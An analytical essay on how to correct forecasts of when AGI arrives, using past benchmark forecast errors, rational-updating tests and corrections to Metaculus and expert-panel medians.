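| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 78% | 89% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 48% | 60% | 40.7% |

Correcting the forecasts in points would have improved two and worsened three. It would have cut the average error across the four benchmarks scored in percentages from 10.1 points to 8.5, but made a nearly perfect forecast for RE-Bench much worse. Correcting them in log-odds would have improved only the Cybench forecast and raised the average error to 13.5 points.

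The direction of the error partly persisted, since four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only just, but its size did not. The 2025 results were on average only 8% ahead of the forecast pace, and any multiplier above about 1.17 would have made the forecasts worse, judged by squared errors in the logarithm of the pace. The tournament may have used an earlier deadline for MATH than Metaculus did, but even a MATH result of 90% would give multipliers of 1.3 and 1.6, both still too large.

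The smaller errors don't show that forecasters learned, because different people answered. In the tournament, superforecasters and subject experts tried to persuade each other and made forecasts about two years ahead. The AI Digest survey was open to anyone, asked for forecasts one year ahead, and mostly attracted people who followed AI closely and had short timelines. Some of its respondents had also seen the o3 results, which gave them a much better starting point. Any of these differences could explain the smaller errors.

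Steinhardt's contest comes closer to following the same people. In 2022, the results on both MATH and MMLU were far above what Hypermind's forecasters expected. In 2023, the MATH result fell within their range, but the MMLU result was again far above it. Steinhardt thought he had also underestimated progress in the first year, and he published his own forecasts for the second. The MATH result was slightly below his median, at the 41st percentile, and the MMLU result was above it, at the 66th.

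Correcting Steinhardt's second forecast by the first-year error would have produced an impossible score. Hypermind's forecasters had expected the score on the MATH benchmark to rise from about 7% to 12.7%. It rose to 50.3%, a gain 7.6 times as large as they expected. Steinhardt then forecast a further gain of about 20 points. Multiplying that gain by 7.6 would have put the forecast score at around 200%.

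### What a run of revisions shows

If a forecaster knew that next year she would probably put AGI earlier, she should put it earlier now. For a rational forecaster who gives an event probability $\pi_t$ today, the expected value of her next probability is the present one:

$$E_t[\pi_{t+1}] = \pi_t$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Her forecast can still change a lot, but she should not be able to predict the average direction of the change.

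Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn this rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. They measure uncertainty at probability $\pi$ as $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose someone watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads, starting at 25%. The movement of her forecast is the sum of its squared changes. If the first toss is tails, her forecast drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

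Augenblick and Rabin tested the forecasts of more than 3,000 people who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. If AGI forecasters share this tendency, their latest revision is probably a little too large.

A long run of revisions in one direction suggests the opposite problem, reacting too slowly to evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence, so the same forecaster could overreact to every new benchmark score and still take years to adjust to a change as large as the arrival of ChatGPT.

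But repeated revisions to an AGI date are weak evidence of irrationality, because the rule applies to probabilities and averages, and most forecasters publish medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in five years and a 40% chance that it takes 50. Her median is five years. If tomorrow's news will reveal which is true, her next median will be five years with 60% probability and 50 years with 40%, an average of 23 years. She should expect her median to move to a later date even though her probabilities are rational.

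The passage of time can also produce a run of revisions in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same small chance of arriving each month, and her median is ten years away. Each year without AGI then moves her median date one year later. She might keep moving it later for a decade, but the chance each month that AGI arrives balances those revisions.

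Even a series of average dates would show little about whether a forecaster is rational, because outsiders don't know how wide a range of outcomes she has in mind. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any such series, some rational forecaster would be very likely to produce it. Probabilities for a fixed deadline are more useful, but Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) of at least three for the test. A ten-point change contributes only 0.01, so a grader would need 300 of them.

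A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecasts more certain. It replied that uncertainty should fall on average, unless the project was "messing something up", but could easily rise. If progress looked slower, for example, the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### How individual AGI forecasts have moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI dates that two of the project's members forecast over several years. Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough conversions from the probability he gave to human-level AI by 2040, and his November 2020 median was for a "point of no return", which may differ from AGI.

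| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

By April 2025, Lifland had moved his median earlier five times in a row, counting a step to 2035 in mid-2024. If each revision was equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. He may have been reacting slowly to the evidence, and someone who noticed the pattern might have adjusted his next forecast to be earlier still. But he then moved his median later, to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, partly because of corrections to the group's timelines model and evidence that AI tools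 could slow programmers down.

Most other forecasters who have published several dates moved in roughly the same way. In 2023 and 2024 they tended to move their AGI dates earlier, in 2025 later, and in the first months of 2026 earlier again. As another example of a later date, Sarma and colleagues mention the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in late 2025 described AGI as a decade away. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier, and the AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

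A correction based on recent revisions would thus have pointed the wrong way twice in about 18 months. Forecasters also reacted to the same news, such as a new model or a study of programmers, so their changes of direction were not independent.

Lifland's 2060 median was partly a correction for bias. He had assumed that people drawn to AI safety were likely to have short timelines, so he leaned towards later dates. He spent the next four years undoing that adjustment, though nobody knows yet which of his medians was most accurate.

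### Repairing the cause

If a forecaster knows why a forecast was wrong, she can fix the cause instead of adjusting the date. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the best-known example. She estimated how much computation training a transformative AI would take, using comparisons such as the human brain, and how fast the computation available to AI developers was growing. Dividing the gap between the required and available computation by the growth rate gave a date in the 2050s.

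Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares Ajeya Cotra's inputs, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with later estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, to multiply by 3.6 a year, but Epoch AI's estimates put the figure at 10.7. Their forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. The main error was algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year and Epoch AI put at 200%. It accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

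Davidson's version, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. A later analyst, John Crox, put Epoch AI's figures into it and got 2030. Scaling the model's output instead gives 2034. Effective compute grew $\ln 10.7 / \ln 3.6 \approx 1.85$ times as fast as forecast, which shortens Davidson's 20-year wait from 2023 to about 11 years. One likely reason for the four-year difference is that a single multiplier can't capture how growth feeds back into research in Davidson's model.

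Scaling also depends on scoring the right input. A grader who had checked only spending and chip prices would have found good forecasts and left the date unchanged. Averaging the errors across all the inputs would have understated the one large error, even though a small change in a yearly growth rate has a huge effect over decades.

Repair looks better than scaling here, but it benefits from hindsight. Cotra had said that she had researched algorithmic progress less than any other part of the model, so a careful reader in 2020 could have suspected that her estimate was wrong, but it was harder to know whether it was too high or too low. Her main source was a study in which the computation needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing by 68% a year. She then assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can optimise for a narrow benchmark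 more easily than for general ability. That adjustment was sensible, but it was in the wrong direction and accounts for nearly a third of her error on this input.

The corrected date of 2030 isn't certain either. If we use Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress instead of the single figure of 200%, effective compute grew between 1.4 and 2.2 times as fast as forecast. Many people in the field also now believe in a date of 2030, which makes it tempting to stop looking for errors.

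Some forecasts aren't derived from inputs that can be corrected. When researchers put the 2022 superforecasters' estimates into Cotra's model, the model gave earlier dates than the superforecasters did when asked directly. The superforecasters therefore seem to have based their AGI dates on something else, so correcting their estimates of spending or algorithmic progress might change those dates very little.

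### Allowing for errors nobody has found

Lifland makes a separate allowance for mistakes he cannot name. In April 2025, two versions of the AI Futures Project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. He chose 2030, partly because the model might contain mistakes, leave out important factors or use a poor framework. The group found errors in the model a few months afterward, and correcting them moved his AGI forecast to a later date. In August 2026 he made a smaller allowance because the newer model had been tested more thoroughly.

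His allowances sometimes move dates earlier. In January 2026 he put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did, but he put AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's gap between the two milestones was too long because it left out AI's help with designing hardware and with the wider economy.

This approach can account for changes in a model that a fixed error ratio would miss. But it relies heavily on the forecaster's judgement, and Cotra used the same kind of judgement when she slowed her estimate of algorithmic progress. Forecasters could make these allowances easier to check by publishing the model's date, their own date and the reasons for the difference, as Lifland does.

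### What remains untested

Nobody has shown that correcting a forecaster's short-term errors improves her AGI date, because AGI has not arrived. Only AGI predictions whose dates have passed have clearly failed, and all of those were too early. Sarma and colleagues cite a study that examined 95 AI timeline predictions and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Most older predictions were informal and vague, so they are a poor basis for an error ratio.

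Short-term accuracy may also be a poor guide to who is right in the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's first 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so although the long-term forecasts were of risks rather than dates, picking the most accurate short-term forecasters would not have favoured any particular view of those risks. When the 2030 questions resolve, we will see whether accuracy over two or three years carries over to forecasts of five to eight years, still far less than the 24 years the LEAP experts were forecasting.

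Forecasts may also affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of early AGI can attract money and researchers, which may speed up development, while forecasts of late AGI can have the opposite effect. A widely believed correction could therefore change the error it was meant to remove. When AGI arrives, every forecast of its date will be scored against the same event, so even thousands of forecasts will provide only one independent outcome.

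## How far the corrections move AGI dates

The corrected dates below show how far each correction moves a forecast of AGI's arrival, but nobody can check whether it improves the forecast until AGI arrives. The dates are original calculations, which neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute has published. Most of them take errors made by other people, such as AI Digest's respondents or those in *AI 2027*, and use them to correct forecasts by Metaculus users and LEAP experts. This is a large assumption, because these groups may make different mistakes.

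The median wait for AGI on Metaculus is 4.3 years, from the end of July 2026 to 8 November 2030. The LEAP experts' median wait is 24 years, from 2026 to 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Each correction changes the wait and adds the new wait to the starting date. The corrected LEAP dates are in whole years because the panel's own dates are. The day of the Metaculus snapshot is uncertain, but even if it dates from late October, the corrected medians would move by about two months at most.

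### Borrowed error ratios

The five benchmark results that Epoch AI collected for 2025 imply progress about 8% faster than AI Digest's respondents expected, an error ratio of 0.93.

- For Metaculus, 4.3 × 0.93 is 4.0 years, and the median moves from November to July 2030.
- For LEAP, 24 × 0.93 is 22.3 years, and the median moves from 2050 to 2048.

These shifts are small compared with their uncertainty. If the five results are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.56, which puts the corrected Metaculus median between late 2028 and spring 2033 and LEAP's between 2039 and 2063. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the Metaculus range widens to between September 2027 and late 2040, and LEAP's to between 2032 and 2106.

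The same respondents made a larger error on revenue. Their ratio was about 0.79, measured against the growth they seem to have expected, and applying it gives December 2029 for Metaculus and 2045 for LEAP. Someone who trusts revenue more than benchmarks would therefore move LEAP's date by five years instead of two.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, moves both forecasts later. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace makes each wait 1.33 times as long as forecast. The Metaculus wait becomes 5.7 years, ending in April 2032, and LEAP's becomes 32 years, ending in 2058. Gradings of the scenario range from 58% to 90% of its pace, which puts the Metaculus median between spring 2031 and December 2033 and LEAP's between 2053 and 2067.

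An average pace hides large differences between the scenario's predictions. The AI Futures Project predicted that OpenAI would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so the wait was 3 times as long as predicted. Correcting LEAP's forecast by this ratio alone would delay AGI by 48 years, to 2098.

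Revenue in the same scenario points to earlier dates. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $18 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. According to Todd, the scenario had it at $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. On a logarithmic scale, revenue grew about 1.6 times as fast as predicted over those nine months. The ratio of predicted to actual growth is therefore 0.63, which would bring the Metaculus forecast forward to April 2029 and the LEAP forecast to 2041.

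There are two more reasons not to rely on the 1.33 ratio. First, the scenario described its writers' most likely year, while both base forecasts are medians. Eli Lifland's median forecast from the same month would have a ratio of about 0.5 if the scenario's pace holds, which would move the base forecasts to September 2028 and 2038. Second, the pace may be out of date. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by an amount that the scenario reached only five months later. Reaching it took 19 months instead of the scenario's 24, a ratio of 0.79. That ratio rests on METR's rough estimate for a single company, but it would bring LEAP's date forward by five years instead of delaying it by eight.

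### The Olympiad result

The largest correction here comes from a single event. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the subject experts in the 2022 tournament had given that outcome an 8.6% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* dates their forecasts to between June and October 2022. If the experts' median date for the medal was mid-2030, they expected a wait of about 92 months from the end of October, and the actual wait was about 33:

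$$\frac{33}{92} \approx 0.36$$

Counting from mid-June instead gives 0.38. The median date affects the result more than the starting date does. A median of 2028 would give 0.48, and a median of 2033 would give 0.26.

A ratio of 0.36 shortens the Metaculus wait to about 18 months, ending in February 2028, and LEAP's to 8.6 years, ending in about 2035. LEAP's date moves 15 years because AI did well on six mathematics problems earlier than expected. Truncation bias also affects this ratio, since any question with a median of mid-2030 that resolved by July 2025 would have a ratio of 0.36 or less.

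The tournament's experts are similar to LEAP's, and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited both groups. But the tournament's experts made their forecasts nearly four years earlier, before ChatGPT came out, and many people who work on AI have changed their minds since.

### LEAP's own errors

It would be better to correct LEAP's forecast with its own errors, but the several already known are so large that they give absurd dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. If it did so a month after the survey closed, the error ratio is below 0.02, and the LEAP experts' corrected AGI median is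 September 2026, which has already passed.

The 33% was five problems out of 15. According to a comment on the results, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and between them had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those already solved. The expert median also doesn't show how widely forecasters disagreed. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

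Other LEAP errors have the same problem in a milder form. Murphy and colleagues reported a median forecast that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and AI passed that score within about a year, so the ratio is at most 0.2. The ratio for the Millennium Prize Problems is just under 0.1. Applying these ratios to AGI gives 2031 and 2028, respectively. But truncation bias distorts all these ratios, because the forecasts were for several years ahead and the panel has existed only since mid-2025.

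A forecast for a fixed date avoids that problem. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, or 1.18 doublings. If the longest horizon on 31 December is six hours, as Todd forecast, it will have doubled twice, and the ratio of forecast to actual doublings will be 0.59. Correcting by that ratio would move LEAP's AGI median to 2040. It would move the Metaculus median to February 2029 if Metaculus users made the same error.

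This looks like the fairest single correction for LEAP, though it still depends on one benchmark in one year. The same experts answered the time horizon and AGI questions in the same weeks, so they had little chance to learn from the error before forecasting AGI, though they had more chance to learn from the earlier misses. The Forecasting Research Institute found that panelists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 slightly raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Neither change suggests that the panel had completely rethought its timelines.

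### Changing the slope

No one has estimated a reliable regression slope for AI dates, so the 0.7 used here is only an illustration. Suppose forecasters are unbiased when they expect a wait of 2.6 years, as in the earlier example. The corrected wait is then

$$T' = 2.6\left(\frac{T}{2.6}\right)^{0.7}$$

The correction shortens the Metaculus wait for AGI from 4.3 years to 3.7, which moves the median seven months earlier, to April 2030. It shortens the LEAP wait from 24 years to 12.3, which moves the median 12 years earlier, to 2038. The same correction shortens LEAP's wait far more because that wait is more than nine times the length at which the forecasters are unbiased, while the Metaculus wait is less than twice that length.

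Even a slope near 1 can move the LEAP date by years. Raising the slope from 0.9 to 1.1 moves it from 2045 to 2056, but moves the Metaculus date only from August 2030 to January 2031. The dates also depend on the forecast length at which forecasters are unbiased. Most scored AI forecasts look about a year ahead, and if forecasters are unbiased at one year instead of 2.6, a slope of 0.7 gives May 2029 for Metaculus and 2035 for LEAP.

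LEAP's time horizon forecasts suggest that its slope could be below 1. The median expert gave AI a 50% chance of managing eight-hour tasks, at the same 80% success rate, by the end of 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the time horizon reaches six hours by the end of 2026 and keeps growing at the same rate, it will pass eight hours in about February 2027. The experts' ratio for that question would then be about 0.2, compared with 0.59 for their eight-month forecast. They seem to have expected the recent growth to slow sharply after 2026.

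That is one benchmark and one hypothetical growth rate, which isn't enough to estimate a slope. But the eight-hour question has a longer horizon than most AI questions and comes from the same survey as the AGI forecast. Whatever the result, we will learn more from it about LEAP's AGI date than from another round of year-end benchmark forecasts.

### Widening the spread

To widen a forecast, we first need a full distribution. A lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, has quartiles 1.349 standard deviations apart, so its standard deviation comes from the quartiles of the wait:

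$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(\text{upper quartile}/\text{lower quartile})}{1.349}$$

This gives 1.35 for Metaculus, with unrounded quartiles of 1.65 and 10.2 years, and 0.81 for LEAP, with quartiles of 13 and 39. The probability of AGI within ten years is then:

- Metaculus: $\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(10/4.27)}{1.35}\right) = \Phi(0.63)$, or 74%
- LEAP: $\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(10/24)}{0.81}\right) = \Phi(-1.07)$, or 14%

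Multiplying both standard deviations by 1.5 divides the numbers in the second brackets by 1.5. The Metaculus probability falls to 66% and LEAP's rises to 24%. If we include the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100, the same change raises LEAP's probability from 11% to 19%.

Widening the forecasts pulls both probabilities towards 50%. For a ten-year deadline, this lowers the Metaculus probability, because ten years is later than the Metaculus median, and raises LEAP's, because ten years is earlier than LEAP's median. A three-year deadline is earlier than both medians, so both probabilities rise, from 40% to 43% for Metaculus and from about 0.4% to nearly 4% for LEAP. LEAP's spread therefore matters more than its median to someone who worries mainly about AGI arriving very soon.

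A factor of 1.5 is near the bottom of the range that past errors suggest. The 16 numeric questions on Metaculus implied a factor of 4.3, with a lower limit of 1.35. A factor of 4.3 would make the ten-year probabilities 56% for Metaculus and 32% for LEAP. Both are close to what someone would say if they knew almost nothing about AI except the two medians and the 80%.

Recent surprises are consistent with modest widening of the forecasts. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that its authors inferred in November. Widening by a factor of 1.5 would have raised a 4% chance to 12%. It would also have raised the tournament experts' forecast for the Olympiad medal from 8.6% to 18%, and the superforecasters' from 2.3% to 9%. But in all these cases AI moved faster than expected, so an earlier median would also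 have helped.

Recalibrating probabilities also moves the medians. Raising the experts' average probability for the tournament's four AI outcomes from 24.6% to 50% multiplies the odds by 3.1. This adjustment relies on an assumption about similar events that did not happen, but it is useful for comparing the methods. Applying the same multiplier to the odds of AGI arriving before each date moves the Metaculus median to April 2028 and the LEAP median to 2040. The wait shortens by 61% for Metaculus but only 43% for LEAP, because the Metaculus distribution is wider.

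### The chance that AGI comes after 2100

The LEAP panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, but the fitted curve already puts 8% of the probability after that, and widening it by a factor of 1.5 raises the figure to 18%. This inconsistency hardly affects the ten-year probability, but it matters a lot for the panel's chance of AGI this century.

Another approach treats the 20% as the late end of one long distribution. The panel's answers then become a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. A lognormal curve with a median wait of 31 years and a standard deviation of 1.03 passes within about a year of all four points, a surprisingly good fit for answers to two separate questions. Using one curve lets a correction change the 80% as well as the dates.

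| Error ratio | Median, with later dates included | AGI before 2100 | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2057 | 80% | 14% |
| 0.93 | 2055 | 82% | 15% |
| 1.33 | 2067 | 72% | 9% |
| 0.36 | 2037 | 97% | 46% |

These medians are later than the ones above because they no longer assume that AGI arrives this century. The calculation assumes that everyone who doubts AGI will arrive before 2100 expects it later. If some of the 20% reflects a belief that AGI will never arrive, multiplying waits should not change that part, and the probabilities in the third column would stay closer to 80%.

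### Combining the corrections

A forecaster can be both biased and too confident, so it makes sense to apply both a shift and a widening. Shrinkage then reduces the shift. Keeping half of the shift on a logarithmic scale means taking the square root of the error ratio, which turns 0.36 into 0.60 and 1.33 into 1.15. Keeping a quarter means taking the fourth root, which gives 0.77 and 1.07.

The widening stays at 1.5 throughout the table because that is already a cautious figure. LEAP's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and its probabilities include a fixed 20% chance that it doesn't.

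| Correction | Metaculus median | Metaculus, within ten years | LEAP median | LEAP, within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | November 2030 | 74% | 2050 | 11% |
| Ratio 0.93 (benchmarks in 2025) | July 2030 | 75% | 2048 | 13% |
| Ratio 1.33 (*AI 2027*) | April 2032 | 66% | 2058 | 6% |
| Ratio 0.36 (Olympiad) | February 2028 | 92% | 2035 | 46% |
| Odds multiplied by 3.1 | April 2028 | 90% | 2040 | 27% |
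| Slope 0.7, unbiased at 2.6 years | April 2030 | 77% | 2038 | 32% |
| Spread × 1.5 | November 2030 | 66% | 2050 | 19% |
| Ratio 1.33 and spread × 1.5 | April 2032 | 61% | 2058 | 14% |
| The same, keeping half the shift | July 2031 | 64% | 2054 | 16% |
| The same, keeping a quarter | March 2031 | 65% | 2052 | 18% |
| Ratio 0.36 and spread × 1.5 | February 2028 | 82% | 2035 | 44% |
| The same, keeping half the shift | February 2029 | 75% | 2040 | 31% |
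| The same, keeping a quarter | November 2029 | 71% | 2045 | 24% |

The same correction can affect a forecast's median and its ten-year probability quite differently. With the *AI 2027* ratio and the wider spread, LEAP's median moves eight years later, but its chance of AGI within ten years rises from 11% to 14%. With half of the Olympiad shift and the wider spread, the Metaculus median moves 21 months earlier, but the ten-year probability barely changes. The chance of AGI within two years rises from 29% to 45%.

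For the Olympiad result, keeping a quarter of the shift is more defensible than keeping half. Under the assumptions used earlier for the five benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.5, a single outcome would justify keeping only about 20%. Shrinkage allows for noise in the result, but it cannot remove the selection bias that arises because the result came to attention for being early.

Half or less also seems right for *AI 2027*, for different reasons. Its pace is an average of many predictions, but they come from one small group. Based on the November estimate, progress also seems to have since moved ahead of the scenario in at least one important way.

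If only a quarter of either shift is applied, the two error records no longer produce very different dates. The Metaculus median falls between November 2029 and March 2031, and LEAP's falls between 2045 and 2052. Much of this agreement comes from the shrinkage, which moves both sets of corrected dates back towards the original forecasts.

### What moves the answer most

The table below compares the choices by dividing the longest corrected wait by the shortest. The error-set row compares the Olympiad result with *AI 2027*. The sample row uses the values one standard error either side of the five-benchmark estimate, with a correlation of 0.5. The method row compares slopes of 0.7 and 1.

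| Choice | Metaculus median | LEAP median | Longest wait divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecast | November 2030 | 2050 | 5.6 |
| Error set | February 2028 to April 2032 | 2035 to 2058 | 3.7 |
| Sample | February 2029 to November 2032 | 2040 to 2061 | 2.5 |
| Method | April to November 2030 | 2038 to 2050 | 1.2 for Metaculus, 2.0 for LEAP |

The ranking is approximate. With a full 95% interval, the sample would rank first, because the longest wait would be 13 times the shortest. But that interval includes values nobody has much reason to expect, whereas people have used error sets as different as the ones above. Still, anyone who corrects a forecast with five benchmarks from one year should take the sample about as seriously as the choice of error set.

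The choice of correction method matters least of the factors for Metaculus, but for LEAP it matters about as much as the choice of sample. The method also affects probabilities more than medians. Widening the forecasts leaves both medians unchanged but moves each ten-year probability by eight percentage points.

The base forecast comes first partly because the two questions define AGI differently. A reader who has already chosen a definition can't treat the full gap as uncertainty. But a single question can also move a long way in a short time. The Metaculus median has followed this path:

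| Date | Median | Lower and upper quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 and April 2038 |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 and June 2041 |
| Snapshot used here, by late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 and October 2036 |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | |

The February 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which by then had forecasts from about 1,500 people. The median has since moved almost three years later and then back to within two weeks of its February date. Between June and the autumn snapshot alone, it moved 27 months earlier, further than any shift in the combined table except those from the full Olympiad ratio and from multiplying the odds by 3.1. The ten-year probability rose from 63% to 74%, a larger change than the reduction from widening by 1.5.

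The latest move, from November 2030 back to April 2030, was nearly seven months, while the 0.93 ratio moves the median by less than four months. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the factors that users think affect the date, so some users were probably reacting to it. Applied to the December median, the three error ratios give January 2030, May 2031 and February 2028.

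These revisions also increase the risk of counting evidence twice. Mowshowitz thinks many of the changes people made to their timelines in November were overdue updates. If Metaculus users moved their date for that reason, applying the old error ratio to the new date would overcorrect. LEAP has no more recent AGI forecast, so it is unclear whether its experts have done the same.

No plausible correction makes LEAP's forecast match those of the most aggressive forecasters. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Their definition is fairly close to LEAP's but has no cost limit. The fitted Metaculus curve gives 21% by then, and correcting it by the Olympiad ratio raises that to 48%, which is within their range. The fitted LEAP curve gives less than 0.1%, and the same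 correction raises that only to about 2%. To reach 35%, LEAP's waits would have to be about a tenth as long, a correction as large as the panel's error on the Millennium Prize Problems.
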